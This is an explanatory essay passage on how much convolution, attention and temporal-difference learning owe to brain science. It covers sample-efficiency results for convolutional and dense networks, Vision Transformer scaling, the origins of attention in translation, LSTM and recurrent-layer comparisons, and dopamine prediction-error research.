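Locality, the idea from the cortex, divides the number of weights by about 5,600. Weight sharing, which engineers added, divides it by another 50,000 or so, a factor about nine times as large.

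The last column gives a different ranking. Weight sharing saves no computation per image, because the layer still applies its few weights at all 50,176 positions. Locality reduces both the number of weights and the computation.

Neither number is a good estimate of what convolution saves in practice. The dense layer in the table is impractical because it would take up about a terabyte at two bytes per weight. Practical dense networks first compress the image to a thousand numbers or so. The savings also depend on the size of the image. On the 32×32 images used in many experiments, locality saves a factor of only 114 and sharing saves a factor of 1,024.

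More importantly, having fewer weights isn't the same as having less to search. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once, so extra weights add computation to each step without multiplying the number of steps. If training instead tried settings of the weights one at a time, as in the haystack problem, each weight removed would divide the number of settings to try by the number of values that weight could take.

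The number of weights is also a poor guide to how well a network does on new images. In Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, a shallow convolutional network with 138 million weights labelled 87% of the test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. A deeper network with local windows but no sharing had 3.4 million weights, about 40 times fewer, and got 86%. Theory gives little help here. One theorem that Neyshabur quotes limits the gap between a network's error on its training examples and its error on new ones:

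gap ≤ √((description length + log(2/δ)) / 2*m*)

Here *m* is the number of training examples, the description length is the number of bits needed to write the network down, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. With 138 million weights of 16 bits each and 50,000 examples, the limit comes to about 149, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

Large dense networks have no trouble fitting their training images, and they do badly on new ones. What convolution mainly saves, then, is examples.

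### How many examples can the restrictions replace?

A dense network can always imitate a convolutional one by setting the unneeded weights to zero and making the others repeat. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, point out that any disadvantage of dense networks must therefore come from the architecture and the training method together. They prove that the disadvantage exists for a task in which each example is a list of *d* random numbers, labeled by whether the squares of the first half add up to more than the squares of the second half. A convolutional network can learn this from a fixed number of examples, however long the list, while a dense network with the usual random starting weights, trained by ordinary gradient descent, needs a number that grows in proportion to *d*².

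The proof relies on a symmetry. The starting weights favour no direction, and gradient descent preserves this property, so rotating all the training and test data would leave the network's predictions unchanged. (A rotation here mixes the *d* numbers with one another, as turning a map mixes north with east.) A dense network that learns the task can therefore learn every rotated version of it from the same number of examples, and those examples must contain enough information to identify the version. The number of versions that differ noticeably grows like 2 raised to a multiple of *d*². Each label carries at most one bit, so the network needs on the order of *d*² labels to identify the right version. The convolutional network doesn't need that information from the labels, because its design already separates the first half of the list from the second.

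That design suits the task unusually well, because the network in the proof pools over exactly the two halves that matter and has little more to learn than how to weigh two totals. The theorem shows that a large gap is possible, but not how large the gap is for photographs.

A second task in the same paper looks more like vision. The image is a row of *d* pixels, all black except for two white ones, and the network must say whether the white pixels are adjacent or have one black pixel between them. Any method that treats all pixels alike needs at least *d*/10 examples to bring its error down to 25%, because it has no way to determine whether two pixels are neighbours if neither was white in its training examples. This includes Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that breaks the symmetry under rotation but still treats all pixels alike. A convolutional network reaches zero error after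 at most log2(1/δ) + 2 examples, where δ is the chance of failure. For a row of 50,000 pixels, the other methods need at least 5,000 examples, while the convolutional network needs at most nine for a 1% chance of failure.

*Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) separates the benefit of weight sharing from that of locality. It uses artificial images with *k* patches of *d* pixels each, where the signal that determines the label can appear in any patch. Up to constant factors, a convolutional network needs at most *k* + *d* training examples, a network with local windows but no weight sharing needs at least *kd* and at most *k*(*k* + *d*), and a dense network needs at least *k*²*d*.

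Suppose an image has 196 patches of 256 pixels, as a 224×224 picture in one colour does. Leaving out the constants, the formulas give about 450 examples for the convolutional network, between 50,000 and 89,000 with locality alone, and at least 9.8 million for the dense network. Locality and sharing each reduce the number of examples by a factor of at least 111. In these formulas the two minimum savings are always equal, at *kd*/(*k* + *d*), whereas the count of weights made sharing look far more valuable than locality. The constants could change the actual numbers a good deal, but the comparison suggests that the count of weights is a poor guide to which restriction matters more.

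### Taking convolution apart on real images

On real images, locality seems to matter most. Neyshabur built a deep and a shallow convolutional network and then two relaxed versions of each. One relaxed version kept the windows but let every position have its own weights, and the other connected everything to everything. He chose the sizes so that each dense version had about 256 million weights. After 4,000 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images, the networks had these accuracies on new ones:

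| Version | Deep | Shallow |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 89.8% | 87.1% |
| Local windows, no sharing | 86.1% | 85.9% |
| Dense | 63.6% | 78.6% |

Locality accounts for 22 of the 26 points between the deep dense network and the deep convolutional one, and for 7 of the 8 points between the shallow ones. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the shallow network did slightly better without weight sharing.

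This experiment probably understates the value of sharing. Sharing helps when the same object can appear anywhere in the picture, and the objects in CIFAR-10 are usually in the middle. Neyshabur also trained on altered copies of the images, which can teach a network to ignore small shifts, but the dense networks still fell well short.

d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues asked when during training the restrictions do their work. In *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions* (2019), they trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and saved copies of it at various points. They rewrote each copy as a dense network that computed exactly the same thing, with zeros for the missing connections, and continued to train it with every weight free to change.

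The convolutional network reached about 72% accuracy, and an ordinary dense network about 57%. A dense network that started as an untrained convolutional one, with random filters but the same zeros and repeated weights, reached about 62%. When the researchers removed the restrictions after about 20 passes through the data, the resulting network did slightly better than the convolutional network it came from. It also kept nearly all of its convolutional structure. In such networks, the weights outside the windows never made up more than 8% of the total size of the weights, compared with 97% in an ordinary dense network. The few weights that grew there formed faint silhouettes of whole objects, which were useless alone but helped the local filters.

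So some settings of the dense network's weights work as well as the convolutional solutions, but gradient descent from an ordinary random start doesn't find them. D'Ascoli and colleagues think the restrictions help mostly early in training, by leading the network into a good region of weight space. Their main results come from one small architecture, but the pattern was similar with a larger network on a 100-class image dataset.

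In principle, a learner could also find these restrictions itself. Neyshabur tried this with a training rule called β-LASSO, which at each step pushes every weight towards zero by a small fixed amount and then deletes any weight below a threshold. The rule contains nothing about images. It raised the shallow dense network from 78.6% to 85.2% on CIFAR-10, close to the 85.9% of the version with built-in windows and about as good as the best convolutional networks of 2013. The remaining connections in the first layer formed small local patches, and there were fewer of them than in the network with built-in windows.

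So a general preference for few connections was enough to recover the idea that engineers had taken from the cortex, using only 50,000 small pictures. Locality can be learned gradually, since neighbouring pixels resemble each other and every image gives some evidence of the layout. But the search started from a network with 256 million weights, took 4,000 passes through the data and ran no faster as it deleted connections. Neyshabur had also modelled the dense network's layers on a convolutional design, and a dense network of the same size with a more ordinary shape scored 3.5 points lower under normal training.

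Weight sharing did not emerge. Neyshabur didn't try to learn it, because his theory suggests that sharing helps only if the pattern of repeated weights is simple to describe. "Use the same weights at every position" is a very short description, which a person had already supplied.

### What happens with hundreds of millions of images?

If the restrictions mainly replace examples, they should matter less as examples become plentiful. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google tested this in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) with the Vision Transformer, which applies the Transformer from language models to pictures. It cuts a 224×224 image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels and treats them like words in a sentence. Each patch can draw information from every other patch in every layer, so the network has no built-in windows after the first step. At the start of training, it also has no information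 about which patches are next to each other.

After training on ImageNet, with 1.3 million images, the Vision Transformers scored a few percentage points below ResNets of comparable size, a family of convolutional networks dating from 2015. The larger Vision Transformers' disadvantage shrank with 14 million images, and they came out ahead with 303 million images from an internal Google collection. When trained on random parts of that collection, a Vision Transformer that was slightly faster than a standard ResNet did much worse with 9 million images and better with 90 million.

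With the full collection, the Vision Transformers needed two to four times less computation than ResNets to reach the same accuracy. At that scale convolution had become a net disadvantage of 0.3 to 0.6 orders of magnitude in training compute. The paper also reports a larger gap, in which one Vision Transformer slightly beat the best earlier ResNet with about a fifteenth of the training time on the same type of chip. But Dosovitskiy and colleagues warn that training schedules and other settings affect such figures, and the factor of two to four comes from their controlled comparison. That factor applies specifically to ResNets. Some of the gap may reflect the age of that design rather than convolution itself, so a newer convolutional network could narrow it.

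The extra images seem to have taught the Vision Transformer part of what convolution assumes. After training, its learned position codes were most alike for nearby patches and reflected the rows and columns of the grid. Hand-made codes for the two-dimensional layout brought no significant gain. Some parts of the lowest layers drew only on nearby patches, while others drew on most of the image, which the lowest layers of a convolutional network with small windows can't do. This flexibility may explain why ResNets stopped improving sooner as the data grew. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports that 3% of the large collection, about 9 million images, was enough for the lower layers to develop much the same representations as with all of it, while the higher layers needed much more.

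Researchers also put a convolutional network in front of a Transformer. This hybrid did slightly better than a pure Vision Transformer at small computing budgets, but the advantage disappeared at large ones.

A user with few images can still benefit from the less restricted network if someone else has already trained it on a large dataset, since most of the examples are needed for that first training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues adapted their pre-trained networks to 19 further tasks with only 1,000 examples each, and the largest Vision Transformer averaged 77.6% accuracy, against 76.3% for the best ResNet.

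The Vision Transformer still builds in much of convolution's weight sharing, though it drops most of the locality. It cuts the picture into square patches and processes each with the same weights, which amounts to a convolution with a 16×16 window that moves 16 pixels at a time. Its later layers also apply the same weights to every patch.

Bachmann and colleagues tested plain dense networks, which have neither local connections nor shared weights. Trained only on the CIFAR-10 images, their best one reached 75.4%, while a small ResNet reached 93.2%. They then trained dense networks on about 12 million labelled images from a larger collection before adapting them to CIFAR-10, and the best reached 94.2%. The dense network caught up after seeing about 240 times as many different images as the ResNet had. This ratio is a rough measure of how many examples convolution saved here, and it may understate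 the saving because the dense network saw a wider range of pictures.

The same dense network didn't catch up on ImageNet itself, where it got 43% and the ResNet about 70%, though the ResNet had the advantage of sharper images. Averaging the dense network's predictions over 100 random crops of each test picture raised its score to 51.5%. This suggests that it had trouble with objects away from the centre, a problem that weight sharing is meant to solve.

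Bachmann and colleagues found that, for dense networks, the best number of training examples grew as the 0.65 power of the compute and the best number of weights as the 0.35 power, whereas language models divide the growth about equally. With ten times the compute, a dense network should get about 4.5 times as many examples but only 2.2 times as many weights. Training took relatively little compute because a dense network uses each weight once per image, while a convolutional network reuses its weights at every position. Their largest network took about 450 seconds for one pass through the 12 million images on a single graphics processor, or about 100 hours for the full 800 passes.

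The researchers did not reach the scale at which a dense network might overtake a convolutional one, which they expected to require billions of labelled images and thousands of chips. Their networks also relied on human knowledge, which the researchers had put into the data instead of the network. During training, they randomly flipped and cropped the images and blended pairs of them. Flipping, for example, relies on knowing that a cat facing left is still a cat when it faces right. A dense network trained on all 12 million images without these alterations scored 69.9% on CIFAR-10 after adaptation, while one trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with them scored 75.4%. The alterations also made the learned weights more local.

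## Is the attention in Transformers borrowed from the mind, and what does it save?

The Vision Transformer, which overtook convolutional networks once it had enough images, is an adaptation of a network for language. The main operation in that network is called attention, a word psychologists were using more than a century earlier. Researchers introduced the operation to help a translation program cope with long sentences, and their paper uses the word only after the equations. The name may therefore not mean that the idea came from biology, as the local windows in convolutional networks came from the visual cortex.

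### How attention works

A Transformer handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. An attention layer updates each vector with information from the others. It first multiplies each vector by three sets of learned weights to produce three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The query represents the kind of information that would help with the token, the key represents the kind of information the token has, and the value represents the information itself. These descriptions are rough, since training determines what the numbers represent.

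Suppose a text begins "Rosa thinks she" and the layer is updating the vector for "she". It compares the query for "she" with each of the three keys by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The sum is large when the two vectors match. The layer divides each sum by the square root of the number of entries in a key, then applies the softmax function, which raises *e* to each score and divides the results by their total. This gives positive weights that add up to one. With made-up vectors and a query of (1, 0, 1, 0), the numbers are:

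| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | (3, 0, 1, 2) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| thinks | (0, 3, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 10) |
| she | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (2, 2) |

The output for "she" is the weighted sum of the values:

0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.090 × (0, 10) + 0.245 × (2, 2) = (7.14, 1.39)

Most of it comes from "Rosa", which helps if "she" means Rosa. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer, wrote the calculation for all the tokens at once:

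Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* are matrices of the queries, keys and values, and *d*ₖ is the number of entries in a key. Without the division, long vectors would produce such large scores that the softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token, and the gradients would be close to zero, which would slow learning. Each layer runs several copies of this calculation in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned weights. The original Transformer had eight per layer.

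Training fixes the strength of every connection in a convolutional layer, whereas an attention layer computes its connection strengths for each text, using a rule fixed in training.

### A fix for long sentences

In 2014, neural translation programs usually consisted of two recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, at every step. The encoder compressed the source sentence into a single vector, and the decoder wrote the translation from that vector. The vector was the same size for a fifty-word sentence as for a five-word one, and Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was why such programs did badly on long sentences.

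They kept one vector for every source word instead. Before the decoder produced a word, a small network scored each source vector against the decoder's current state, and a softmax turned the scores into weights. The decoder then used the weighted sum of the source vectors. In the Transformer's terms, the decoder's state was the query, and each source vector was both key and value. Older translation software already tried to align each translated word with the source word it came from. The new part was a soft alignment, spread over several source words and learned with the rest of the network. They wrote, "Intuitively, this implements a mechanism of attention in the decoder."

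Bahdanau and colleagues trained networks with and without attention on the same English and French text and scored them with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation matches human ones. When trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the plain network scored 17.8 and the one with attention scored 26.8. A network with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.5, still higher than the plain network trained on longer ones. The plain network's translations got much worse as sentences got longer, while the attention network trained on the longer sentences showed no decline even at 50 words or more. Attention may not account for all of the gain, because the networks with attention also read the source sentence in both directions, while the plain ones read it only forwards.

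In the SuperDataScience podcast episode *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI*, Cho recalls that Bahdanau, then an intern, arrived one morning with the idea and explained it step by step on paper.

Vaswani and colleagues built a network without recurrence, in which the tokens of a text exchange information directly. Engineers call this self-attention. A recurrent layer needs 1,000 consecutive steps for 1,000 tokens, since each step depends on the one before, whereas an attention layer can process them all at once on parallel chips. Information can also pass between any two tokens in one step. On English-to-German translation, the smaller Transformer scored 27.3 after an estimated 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP of training, while Google's earlier recurrent system had scored 24.6 with seven times as much. On English-to-French, the smaller Transformer scored lower than the recurrent system, but the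 larger one scored higher with about a sixth of the recurrent system's training compute.

### Attention in people and animals

Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, defines attention as "the flexible control of limited computational resources". The eye sees sharply only in a small central area, so people move their eyes several times a second to choose what they see sharply. They can also attend to something without looking at it. In a typical experiment, a person stares at a central point while a cue marks where a faint pattern will probably appear. People do worse when the pattern appears elsewhere, even though the cue doesn't change what reaches the eye from the pattern.

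Recordings from single neurons show part of how attention works in the brain. When an animal attends to a neuron's receptive field, the neuron typically fires 20–30% more. Attention to a feature, such as the colour blue, raises the firing of neurons that prefer blue, wherever their receptive fields are, and lowers the firing of neurons that prefer something very different. In one common description, attention multiplies each neuron's response by a factor. In another, stimuli compete to dominate the response, and attention biases the competition towards the attended stimulus.

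Bahdanau's mechanism resembles this in several ways. It multiplies signals by weights, the weights change from moment to moment, and the softmax makes them compete, since a larger weight for one word leaves less for the rest. The decoder's state also controls the weights, much as a goal directs a person's attention.

Lindsay thinks self-attention has less in common with biological attention. It doesn't use recurrence, which the brain relies on for language and for choosing what to attend to, and it has no obvious equivalent of a goal that directs the choice. It mainly encodes each word in light of the others. She suggests its closest parallel in psychology may be priming, in which, for example, people recognize "doctor" faster after "hospital" than after "school". The best match she finds for biological attention is in image networks that process one small patch at a time and choose where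 to look next, as the eye does.

Self-attention also doesn't save a limited resource. It compares every token with every other, so a text twice as long takes four times as many comparisons. Biological attention selects because the brain can't process everything in full, whereas a Transformer layer processes everything and then weights it.

### A borrowed idea or a borrowed name?

Some leading researchers do see attention as borrowed from the brain. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022) describes attention-based networks as "loosely inspired by attention mechanisms in the brain". This opinion deserves some weight because Yoshua Bengio, one of the paper's 27 authors, also co-wrote the 2014 translation paper. But the three works cited for the claim are all about vision. The latest describes a 2015 network that writes captions for images. According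 to Lindsay, that network took its attention mechanism from the translation work, so the idea would have passed from language engineering to vision.

*The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, argues against the idea that the Transformer's attention was borrowed from the mind. It describes this attention as a measure of how strongly each pair of words is related, which is not what most cognitive neuroscientists mean by the word. It adds that neural circuits mostly multiply activity by the strengths of connections, while attention multiplies queries by keys, which are both activity. That operation would be awkward for neurons.

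Others believe the brain may do something similar, whether or not anyone copied it. *Brain-AI convergence* lists hierarchical, attention-based processing among the features that Transformers share with the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, includes attention among the topics on which neuroscientists could learn from machine learning. If they are right, the brain and machine learning may have reached the same solution separately, which would not be borrowing.

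The evidence suggests that Transformers borrowed the name "attention" from the mind, but not the mechanism. Convolution's local windows can be traced to recordings from cats' brains, but no brain measurement determines any term in the attention equations. The problem that attention was meant to solve and the notion of alignment both came from translation. Attention could still be "loosely inspired" by the mind in a weaker sense. People know from experience that they can look back at part of a sentence, and eye-tracking studies show that readers do this to find out what a pronoun refers to. This intuition may have helped Bahdanau think of a soft search. Even so, most of the credit for what attention saves should go to engineering, with little due to findings about brains.

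### What attention assumes

Like convolution, attention applies the same rule at every position, so the number of weights doesn't grow with the length of the text. Vaswani and colleagues used 512 numbers for each token. For a text of 1,000 tokens, a dense layer with an output the same size as its input would need 512,000², or about 2.6 × 10^11, weights, while their attention layer has about a million.

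Unlike convolution, attention also assumes that a token may need information from any distance, and that the content of the tokens shows where to find it. *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) proves two results about how many training examples this can save. The first concerns a task in which each output depends on only a few tokens and the input describes where those tokens are. A one-layer Transformer with enough heads needs a number of examples that hardly depends on the length of the sequence, while for recurrent networks the number grows as a power of the length, even with unlimited computation. On a simpler version of the task, recurrent networks can do about as well as the Transformer, but ordinary feedforward networks need examples in proportion to the length.

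Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot*, prove that gradient descent finds the solution on a similar task, and that the trained network also works on sequences of lengths not used in training. As with the proofs about convolution, the tasks closely suit the design, so the proofs don't measure the saving on ordinary text.

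Attention has no built-in preference for nearby tokens. When every token can draw on every other, it also doesn't register their order, so each word would get the same output in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". Vaswani and colleagues therefore had to add a code for each token's position to its vector. They made the code from sine and cosine waves, and found that a code learned in training worked almost equally well. A recurrent network needs no such code because it reads the tokens one by one, and it represents recent tokens best. A Transformer has to learn from data how much nearby words matter, just as the Vision Transformer had to learn the layout of an image.

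### A saving that grows with scale

Researchers usually measure what the Transformer saves by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement without it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compares Transformers with other designs in a collection of published results and estimates the gain at 7.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

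Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that no single factor describes the saving. They compared Transformers with an older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network from 1997 whose gates control what its state keeps. They trained both designs at several sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million weights, and fitted a curve to each design's best results.

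The curves are power laws. Suppose the LSTM's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, exceeds the lowest achievable loss by *aC*^−*p* after training compute *C*, and the Transformer's exceeds it by *bC*^−*q*. Setting the two equal shows that the Transformer reaches the LSTM's loss with less compute by a factor of

(*a*/*b*)^(1/*q*) × *C*^(1 − *p*/*q*)

If *p* and *q* are equal, the second part is 1 and the saving is the same at every scale. If *q* is larger, the saving grows with compute. For example, if *p* were 80% of *q*, the saving would grow tenfold for every 100,000-fold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues found a larger exponent for the Transformer, and so a growing saving:

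| Point of comparison | Compute the LSTM needs relative to the Transformer | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Easy target (loss of 5.3) | 7.9 times | 0.9 |
| Harder target (loss of 4.4) | 29 times | 1.5 |
| Compute typical of 2017 | about 77 times | 1.9 |
| Compute typical of 2023 (extrapolated) | 352 times | 2.5 |

The first two figures are for a modern Transformer and the last is for an early-style one, so the growth is, if anything, steeper than the table shows. When the researchers removed refinements introduced since 2017, such as newer position codes and normalization, the exponent hardly changed. Those refinements save a roughly constant factor at every scale, and most save less than a factor of two each.

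A loss of 4.4 means that a model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 81 equally likely ones, so the measurements come from very poor language models. The figure for 2023 is a long extrapolation of Gundlach and colleagues' trend to training runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and it is sensitive to the fitted exponents. They also acknowledge that researchers have put little effort into tuning large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. A Transformer differs from an LSTM in more than attention, so attention can't account for the whole saving. Still, a gain that grows with scale would help explain why earlier estimates of it disagree so much.

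### Newer recurrent networks

The 352-fold saving is relative to a design from the 1990s. Researchers have since built recurrent layers whose updates are simple enough to run in parallel, which removes one of the Transformer's original advantages. The Transformer has a smaller lead over these newer layers, or none.

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, in 672 training runs of models with 80 million to 7 billion weights. The xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same compute at every scale they tried. The researchers attribute this to its recurrent step, which takes less compute than attention on long texts and so leaves more for a larger network. Some of them work for NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

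Merrill, Li and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, made such a comparison in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) with a different recurrent layer, Gated DeltaNet. They used it to replace three of every four attention layers in their own 7-billion-weight Transformer, Olmo 3. The replaced layers had access only to the most recent 4,096 tokens, and the hybrid kept every layer that had access to the whole text. It matched the original's loss on web text with 35% fewer training tokens, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer. After the first stage of training, the hybrid was slightly worse on programming and general questions, but after the second it was better in all five areas tested.

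The researchers kept some attention because a recurrent state has a fixed size. One of their recurrent layers stores about 1 megabyte however long the text is, while a comparable layer with full attention stores 128 megabytes for 32,000 tokens. Recurrent networks therefore have trouble copying text exactly or recalling a detail from much earlier in the text. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, cites a proof that a single Transformer layer is enough to close this gap with Transformers.

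The new recurrent layers also keep much of what made attention useful. Gated DeltaNet computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It adds the value to a grid of numbers at a place determined by the key, partly erases what similar keys had stored there, and reads the grid with the query. It still retrieves information by content, but from a compressed store. The comparison between Transformers and LSTMs therefore combines the effects of two changes, retrieval by content and the removal of recurrence, and the recent results suggest that retrieval by content matters more.

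### What small experiments miss

Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea whose saving grows with compute may look modest in a small experiment. In their experiments, a researcher who tested only the smallest models would have seen the Transformer and its later refinements save about one order of magnitude of compute, rather than the two and a half that the trend implies for 2023. The researcher could have noticed that saving but could not have told from it how important the design would become.

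Some ideas may look harmful in small models but help in larger ones. Merrill and colleagues also trained a purely recurrent model, with no attention. Their fitted curves imply that at 1 billion weights it needs about 1.2 times as many tokens as a Transformer to reach the same loss, while at 70 billion weights the Transformer needs about 1.7 times as many as the recurrent model. A laboratory that chose between them at the smaller size would therefore reject the design that needs fewer tokens at the larger size.

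That reversal is a projection from models of at most a billion weights or so, and the differences between designs are small. The same method predicted a loss of 2.05 for Olmo 3, a Transformer with 32 billion weights, but the actual loss was lower, at 2.02. That error is about as large as the gap between the hybrid and the Transformer at 7 billion weights. The Vision Transformer is a firmer example, because its reversal against convolutional networks was measured.

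Researchers usually limit the compute used in the outer search by testing many designs at small scale and training only the best at full size. If the ranking changes with size, they need either more large runs or a reason to expect that a design will improve with scale. Vaswani and colleagues had such reasons because they could work out in advance that attention would shorten the path between distant words and run in parallel. This kind of reasoning can keep a search from discarding a good design too early. Measurements on small models would not show that benefit.

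## Did reinforcement learning come from dopamine, or the theory of dopamine from reinforcement learning?

The study of the mind contributed little to transformers except the word "attention". It contributed more to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of from examples with correct answers. The field's best-known learning rule grew out of models of how animals learn. In the 1990s neuroscientists found cells in monkeys' brains that seemed to compute the same quantity as the rule and to signal it with dopamine, a chemical messenger between neurons. Engineers had published the rule about ten years earlier, so they did not copy it from those cells.

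### Learning from surprise

An animal learns little from an outcome it already expects. The psychologist Leon Kamin showed this in rats in the late 1960s. He trained them until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then presented a second cue along with the first, followed by the same outcome. The rats did not learn about the second cue. This effect, called blocking, ruled out the idea that animals simply link events that happen close together, because the second cue came just as close to the outcome as the first. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes blocking as the finding that established surprise as the main driver of learning.

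In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea into a formula:

change in a cue's strength = learning rate × (outcome − total prediction from all cues present)

The part in brackets is the prediction error. Suppose the outcome is worth 1 and a light already predicts 1. If a tone then accompanies the light, the error is 1 − 1 = 0, and the tone gains no strength. If the outcome doubles, the error is 2 − 1 = 1, and the tone gains strength. In experiments, rats likewise learned about the second cue when the size of the reward changed.

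The formula treats a whole trial as one event, so it can't describe when during the trial an animal expects the reward. It also fails to explain second-order conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to a cue that has come before another cue but never before the reward itself.

### The temporal-difference rule

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto wanted to explain how animals learn and also to build machines that learn. They published their first major paper on conditioning in 1981, and in 1988 Sutton set out the rule called temporal-difference (TD) learning. It gives each moment, or state, a value *V*, which is a prediction of all the reward still to come. At every step the learner computes an error:

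error = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

Here *r* is the reward received during the step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The learner then multiplies the error by a fraction called the learning rate and adds the result to *V*(now). If the predicted reward suddenly rises, the earlier state must have been worth more than the learner thought.

Suppose an animal sees a light, waits a moment, and gets a reward worth 1. The light and the wait are two states, both with a starting value of 0. The time before the light keeps a value of 0 throughout, since the light comes on unpredictably. With γ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, the errors are:

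| Trial | When the light comes on | Between the light and the wait | At the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

On the first trial the only error is at the reward, and it raises the value of the wait to 0.5. On the second trial the prediction jumps from 0 to 0.5 when the wait begins, before any reward arrives. That error raises the value of the light to 0.25, so on the third trial the light itself produces a positive error. By the tenth trial nearly all the error has moved from the reward to the light. If the reward then fails to arrive on the eleventh trial, the error at that moment is about 0 − 1, or −1.

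Because the light now produces an error of its own, it can teach the animal about an earlier cue, which explains second-order conditioning.

For an engineer, the rule is a source of partial credit, which shortened the twenty-switch search so much. In a long game with a single reward at the end, a program that waited for the result would have to remember every position and then divide the credit among them. A TD learner corrects its estimate of each position as soon as it reaches the next one. These corrections depend on its own predictions, which start as guesses but improve from the end of the game backwards. Programs trained this way have played backgammon and chess at master level.

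### What the recordings showed

Wolfram Schultz had been publishing recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons since the 1980s. In 1997 he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared such recordings with the TD error. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, between 55% and 80% of the recorded neurons fired more in response to an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward. They did not change their firing at a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward did not arrive. These responses match the first and last rows of the table and the missing reward on the eleventh trial.

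Measurements of dopamine itself look similar. *Tamping Ramping* reports that in the nucleus accumbens, which receives signals from many dopamine neurons, dopamine rises at the reward before training and at the cue after many pairings. *Updating dopamine reward signals* reports that the size of dopamine responses in monkeys also closely followed the changing TD error through a task with several steps.

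In a study published in 2013, Steinberg and colleagues tested whether dopamine causes learning in rats or merely accompanies it. They repeated Kamin's blocking procedure, but used light to activate the rats' dopamine neurons. The rats then learned about the second cue, as they should if the stimulation acted as an artificial prediction error.

The neurons can't represent the error perfectly, because they fire slowly at rest and so have little room to signal a negative error by firing less. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, worked out that when rewards come at random, dopamine activity averaged over many trials seems to climb towards the time of the reward, because the positive errors outweigh the negative ones. Another group had taken this climb for a signal of uncertainty.

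### Did animals supply the rule?

TD learning was published nine years before the 1997 paper, so dopamine cannot have inspired it. Studies of animal behaviour could have, and Gershman tests this by comparing Sutton and Barto's 1981 paper with a chapter they published in 1990. Both try to explain conditioning, using largely the same experiments. The main difference is that the chapter uses TD learning. Gershman argues that if the experiments had strongly inspired the rule, Sutton and Barto might have found it in 1981. They needed the years in between to clarify what problem a reward learner has to solve. He adds that similar algorithms had already worked on some problems, but nobody had understood why they succeeded or failed.

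Gershman concludes that animal studies inspired TD learning only in a weak sense. His comparison shows that the animal data were not enough to produce the rule, but not that Sutton and Barto would have found it without the data.

Dudhabhate and Costa give psychology more credit. They describe TD learning as an extension of the Rescorla-Wagner model to real time, and the equations support that description. For a single cue, Rescorla and Wagner's error is *r* − *V*(now). Sutton's rule adds one term, γ*V*(next), the learner's own prediction for the next moment. Without that term, the light in the example would never gain any value, because no reward arrives when it ends. Psychologists therefore supplied most of the formula, as well as the question of how surprise changes a prediction. The remaining term came sixteen years later, from thinking about the problem of delayed reward, which machines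 face as much as animals do.

So psychology narrowed the search for a learning rule, though nobody can count how many rules Sutton and Barto would otherwise have had to try. The theory of dopamine, by contrast, clearly borrowed from reinforcement learning. Schultz had years of recordings, and TD learning gave him and his colleagues a precise quantity to compare them with.

### Predicting a range of rewards

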